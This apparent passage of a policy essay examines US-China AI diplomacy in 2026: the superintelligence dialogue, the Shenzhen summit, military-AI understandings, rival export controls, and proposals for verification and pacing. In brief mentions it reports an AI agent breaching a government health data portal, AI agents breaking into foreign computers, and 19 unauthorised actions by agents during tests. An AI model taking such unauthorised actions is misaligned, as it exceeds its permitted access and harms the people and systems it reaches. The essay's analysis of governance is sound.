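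The two accounts can differ even on the dialogue's name. The White House said both sides would now call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country is a likely trigger. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

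In the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi spoke about AI in one sentence, calling for coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named superintelligence as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not for AI in particular.

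That account does not mention military AI. Bessent announced the understanding in a television interview the next day. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second statement might allow an AI system to choose its own targets once a human had started the operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

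None of these announcements limits training runs, chips or model releases, and none provides for inspections or commits either state to share AI technology with the other. The closest they come to sharing is a plan, which Bessent described in a speech on 10 November, to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. According to VOA, Trump has made clear he does not want to share the American lead with China.

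### Both governments are tightening controls

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips in overseas data centres and increases scrutiny of chip exports to several countries. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, therefore also runs a department that helped write the newest restrictions.

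Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence. Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. China's commerce and foreign ministries objected to the new rule. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that on 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead.

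On 16 October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreign customers' access to them through websites or apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

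These rules would complicate a trade of technology for restraint, because each government would have to make exceptions to its own controls before delivering what it promised. The controls also give each government something to offer. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg in comments carried by NDTV that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". This suggests that Beijing would highly value relief from them. China can threaten to cut off rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs.

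### Who would carry out an agreement?

Asia Society argues that bureaucracy may be a more immediate obstacle than mistrust. In both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models mostly lack the authority to regulate them, and the agencies with that authority lack the expertise. CAISI has the largest group of model testers in the US government but cannot block a release. A June 2026 executive order encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. In China, several ministries, the security services and the armed forces have a stake in AI, and none is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier risks.

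Asia Society expects the dialogue to take at least one to two years to produce narrow measures, starting with risks that both governments recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Nuclear and chemical risks might also be suitable, because neither state wants to help third parties make such weapons. The US Energy Department already has relevant experience, having tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024 for their ability to help with nuclear weapons.

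Washington took another step in early December. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. Auditors who can check a company for its own government could provide part of what an international agreement would need, although this arrangement gives China no right to inspect anything.

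### The case for pressure before bargaining

McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published before the Beijing summit, argues that China will not accept or honor serious limits while it thinks it can catch up. McGuire estimated that China was eight months behind. In his account of the 2024 Geneva talks, the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. Asia Society, however, describes the American delegation as diplomats and White House officials without enough technical capacity of their own.

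McGuire sees three ways to change China's position. The United States could let China catch up and hope it behaves well, wait for a disaster that frightens both governments, or tighten export controls until the gap is too wide to close. He favours the last and thinks it could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. China would then see even modest limits on American AI as a gain for its own security. It would also be more likely to comply, for fear that the United States could use its superior models to detect cheating and help punish it. Meanwhile, the two governments could hold talks limited to safety.

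A country far behind in AI may be more willing to sign an agreement, but a leader that far ahead has less reason to accept limits on itself. McGuire concedes that China would have little leverage. He thinks both countries want to keep biological weapons from terrorists, and Washington might still want an agreement for that purpose, but that would be a reason to restrain third parties more than to slow the leader.

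He also cites the Cold War, saying that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. But the two governments had observed an informal moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 until it collapsed in 1961. McGuire also predicted that China and the United States would not give up the advantages of AI in any military field other than nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding goes further on paper, but it has no definitions or checks, so neither side has to give anything up.

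Official American policy is closer to McGuire's view than to any other in this debate. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), Bessent says the United States "must stay ahead" and calls its AI companies a shield against foreign AI. If the lead is the main defence, any agreement that narrows it looks like a loss of security.

### The case for acting in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, also doubts that the two governments can reach binding agreements now, but he expects each to make its own AI safer because accidents and misuse threaten it whatever the other does. In his view, talks should help both do this better and show each what the other is doing. Without any information, he argues, leaders will assume that the other side has abandoned safety to win.

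The two sides would share mainly methods that improve safety much more than capability. Sheehan gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, which he would want even an adversary to adopt. The United States could offer its experience in testing for dangerous abilities, and China could explain how it registers and tests models under its own regulations.

Each side could test the other's assurances. Sheehan thinks that in a long technical conversation, officials can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. Such impressions are weak evidence about a secret project's work, but they could help if the two states are racing only because each expects the other to, as in the first version of the two-state example.

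Sheehan thinks the United States should refuse outright if Chinese officials offer safety measures in return for looser chip controls. He argues that a government that adopts such measures as a reluctant concession will not carry them out well. This concern is reasonable for testing and safe design, which depend on effort and judgement, but it is less convincing for a cap on training runs, because inspectors could check compliance whatever the government's motives.

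### The case for preparing to slow down

The July statement by AI company employees, "Pacing the Frontier", was motivated more by fear of the technology than of China. The signatories are particularly concerned about AI that designs its successors faster than people can understand or control them. They say that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build them. They include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

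The statement does not ask anyone to slow down yet. A company or country that slowed down alone would risk losing to less cautious rivals. The best argument for developing verification equipment now is that it takes years, so governments that wait until they want a slowdown will have no way to check one. This work can begin before China is willing to accept such an arrangement, but it will be worthwhile as arms control only if China becomes willing later.

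IFP tried to define "pacing." Experts would identify the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing models. Under this definition, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

IFP's 23 recommendations combine stricter export controls with preparation for an agreement. It wants the US government to work with industry on a fully verifiable data centre, run prize competitions for verification technology with money from philanthropists, and use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines for rapid AI progress. Like McGuire, IFP expects a longer lead to give Washington more time and leverage, but it would also start work on verification with China now, which he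 would not. These aims may conflict, because if the United States is trying hard to widen its lead, China could suspect that it wants inspections mainly to gather intelligence.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) partly answer that suspicion in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. Their group, which includes Chinese and American researchers, wants the two countries to develop verification in ways that both can trust. They discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and describe these methods as complementary and unequally mature. McGuire believes that no agreement could be verified at present. Shih and colleagues do not claim that the tools are ready, but they expect the two governments to be able to make more commitments as the tools improve. They also say that public authorities and industry will need to be involved in any mutually acceptable arrangement, so their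 paper is not evidence that either government would admit inspectors.

### What Beijing says it wants

Chinese officials present cooperation and access to technology as parts of the same relationship. At the White House in September, Xi said China and the United States should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). He acknowledged that they compete in AI but said they had even more reason to cooperate. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the two countries' AI dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

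Some Chinese scholars are optimistic about the long term. After the May summit, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) described the prospects for cooperation on AI as "promising". In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), at Tsinghua University, discusses a British report of 19 unauthorised actions during tests by AI agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If AI safety needs proof, American companies would have to supply it too.

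Others expect little to change. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that the Shenzhen summit would not alter Washington's choice to compete with China. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told The Straits Times that success would depend on turning the presidents' agreements into working arrangements. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization wants the United States to move first by addressing the problems created by its new chip rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Before the September summit, Chinese commentators predicted that Washington would tighten its controls and thereby push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency (Asia Times, 2026).

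American analysts suspect that Beijing wants to catch up before it accepts any limits. McGuire cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe made a similar observation about China's attitude to nuclear arms control. A government that thinks this way could still accept limits that were equally strict for the leading state, but it would probably refuse a deal that kept it in second place.

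The two sides are therefore not negotiating a trade of technology for restraint. China wants the United States to loosen its export controls but has not publicly offered to limit its own AI development or admit inspectors in return. On the American side, McGuire and Sheehan disagree about much else, but both would keep export controls out of the safety talks.

Political change could alter these positions. In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can sometimes make arms control possible, according to New Books Network. In the near term, Washington looks likely to increase pressure, as the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have signalled that they will push for stricter chip controls. The US–China trade truce expires on 10 January. Before then, Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami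 on 14–15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).
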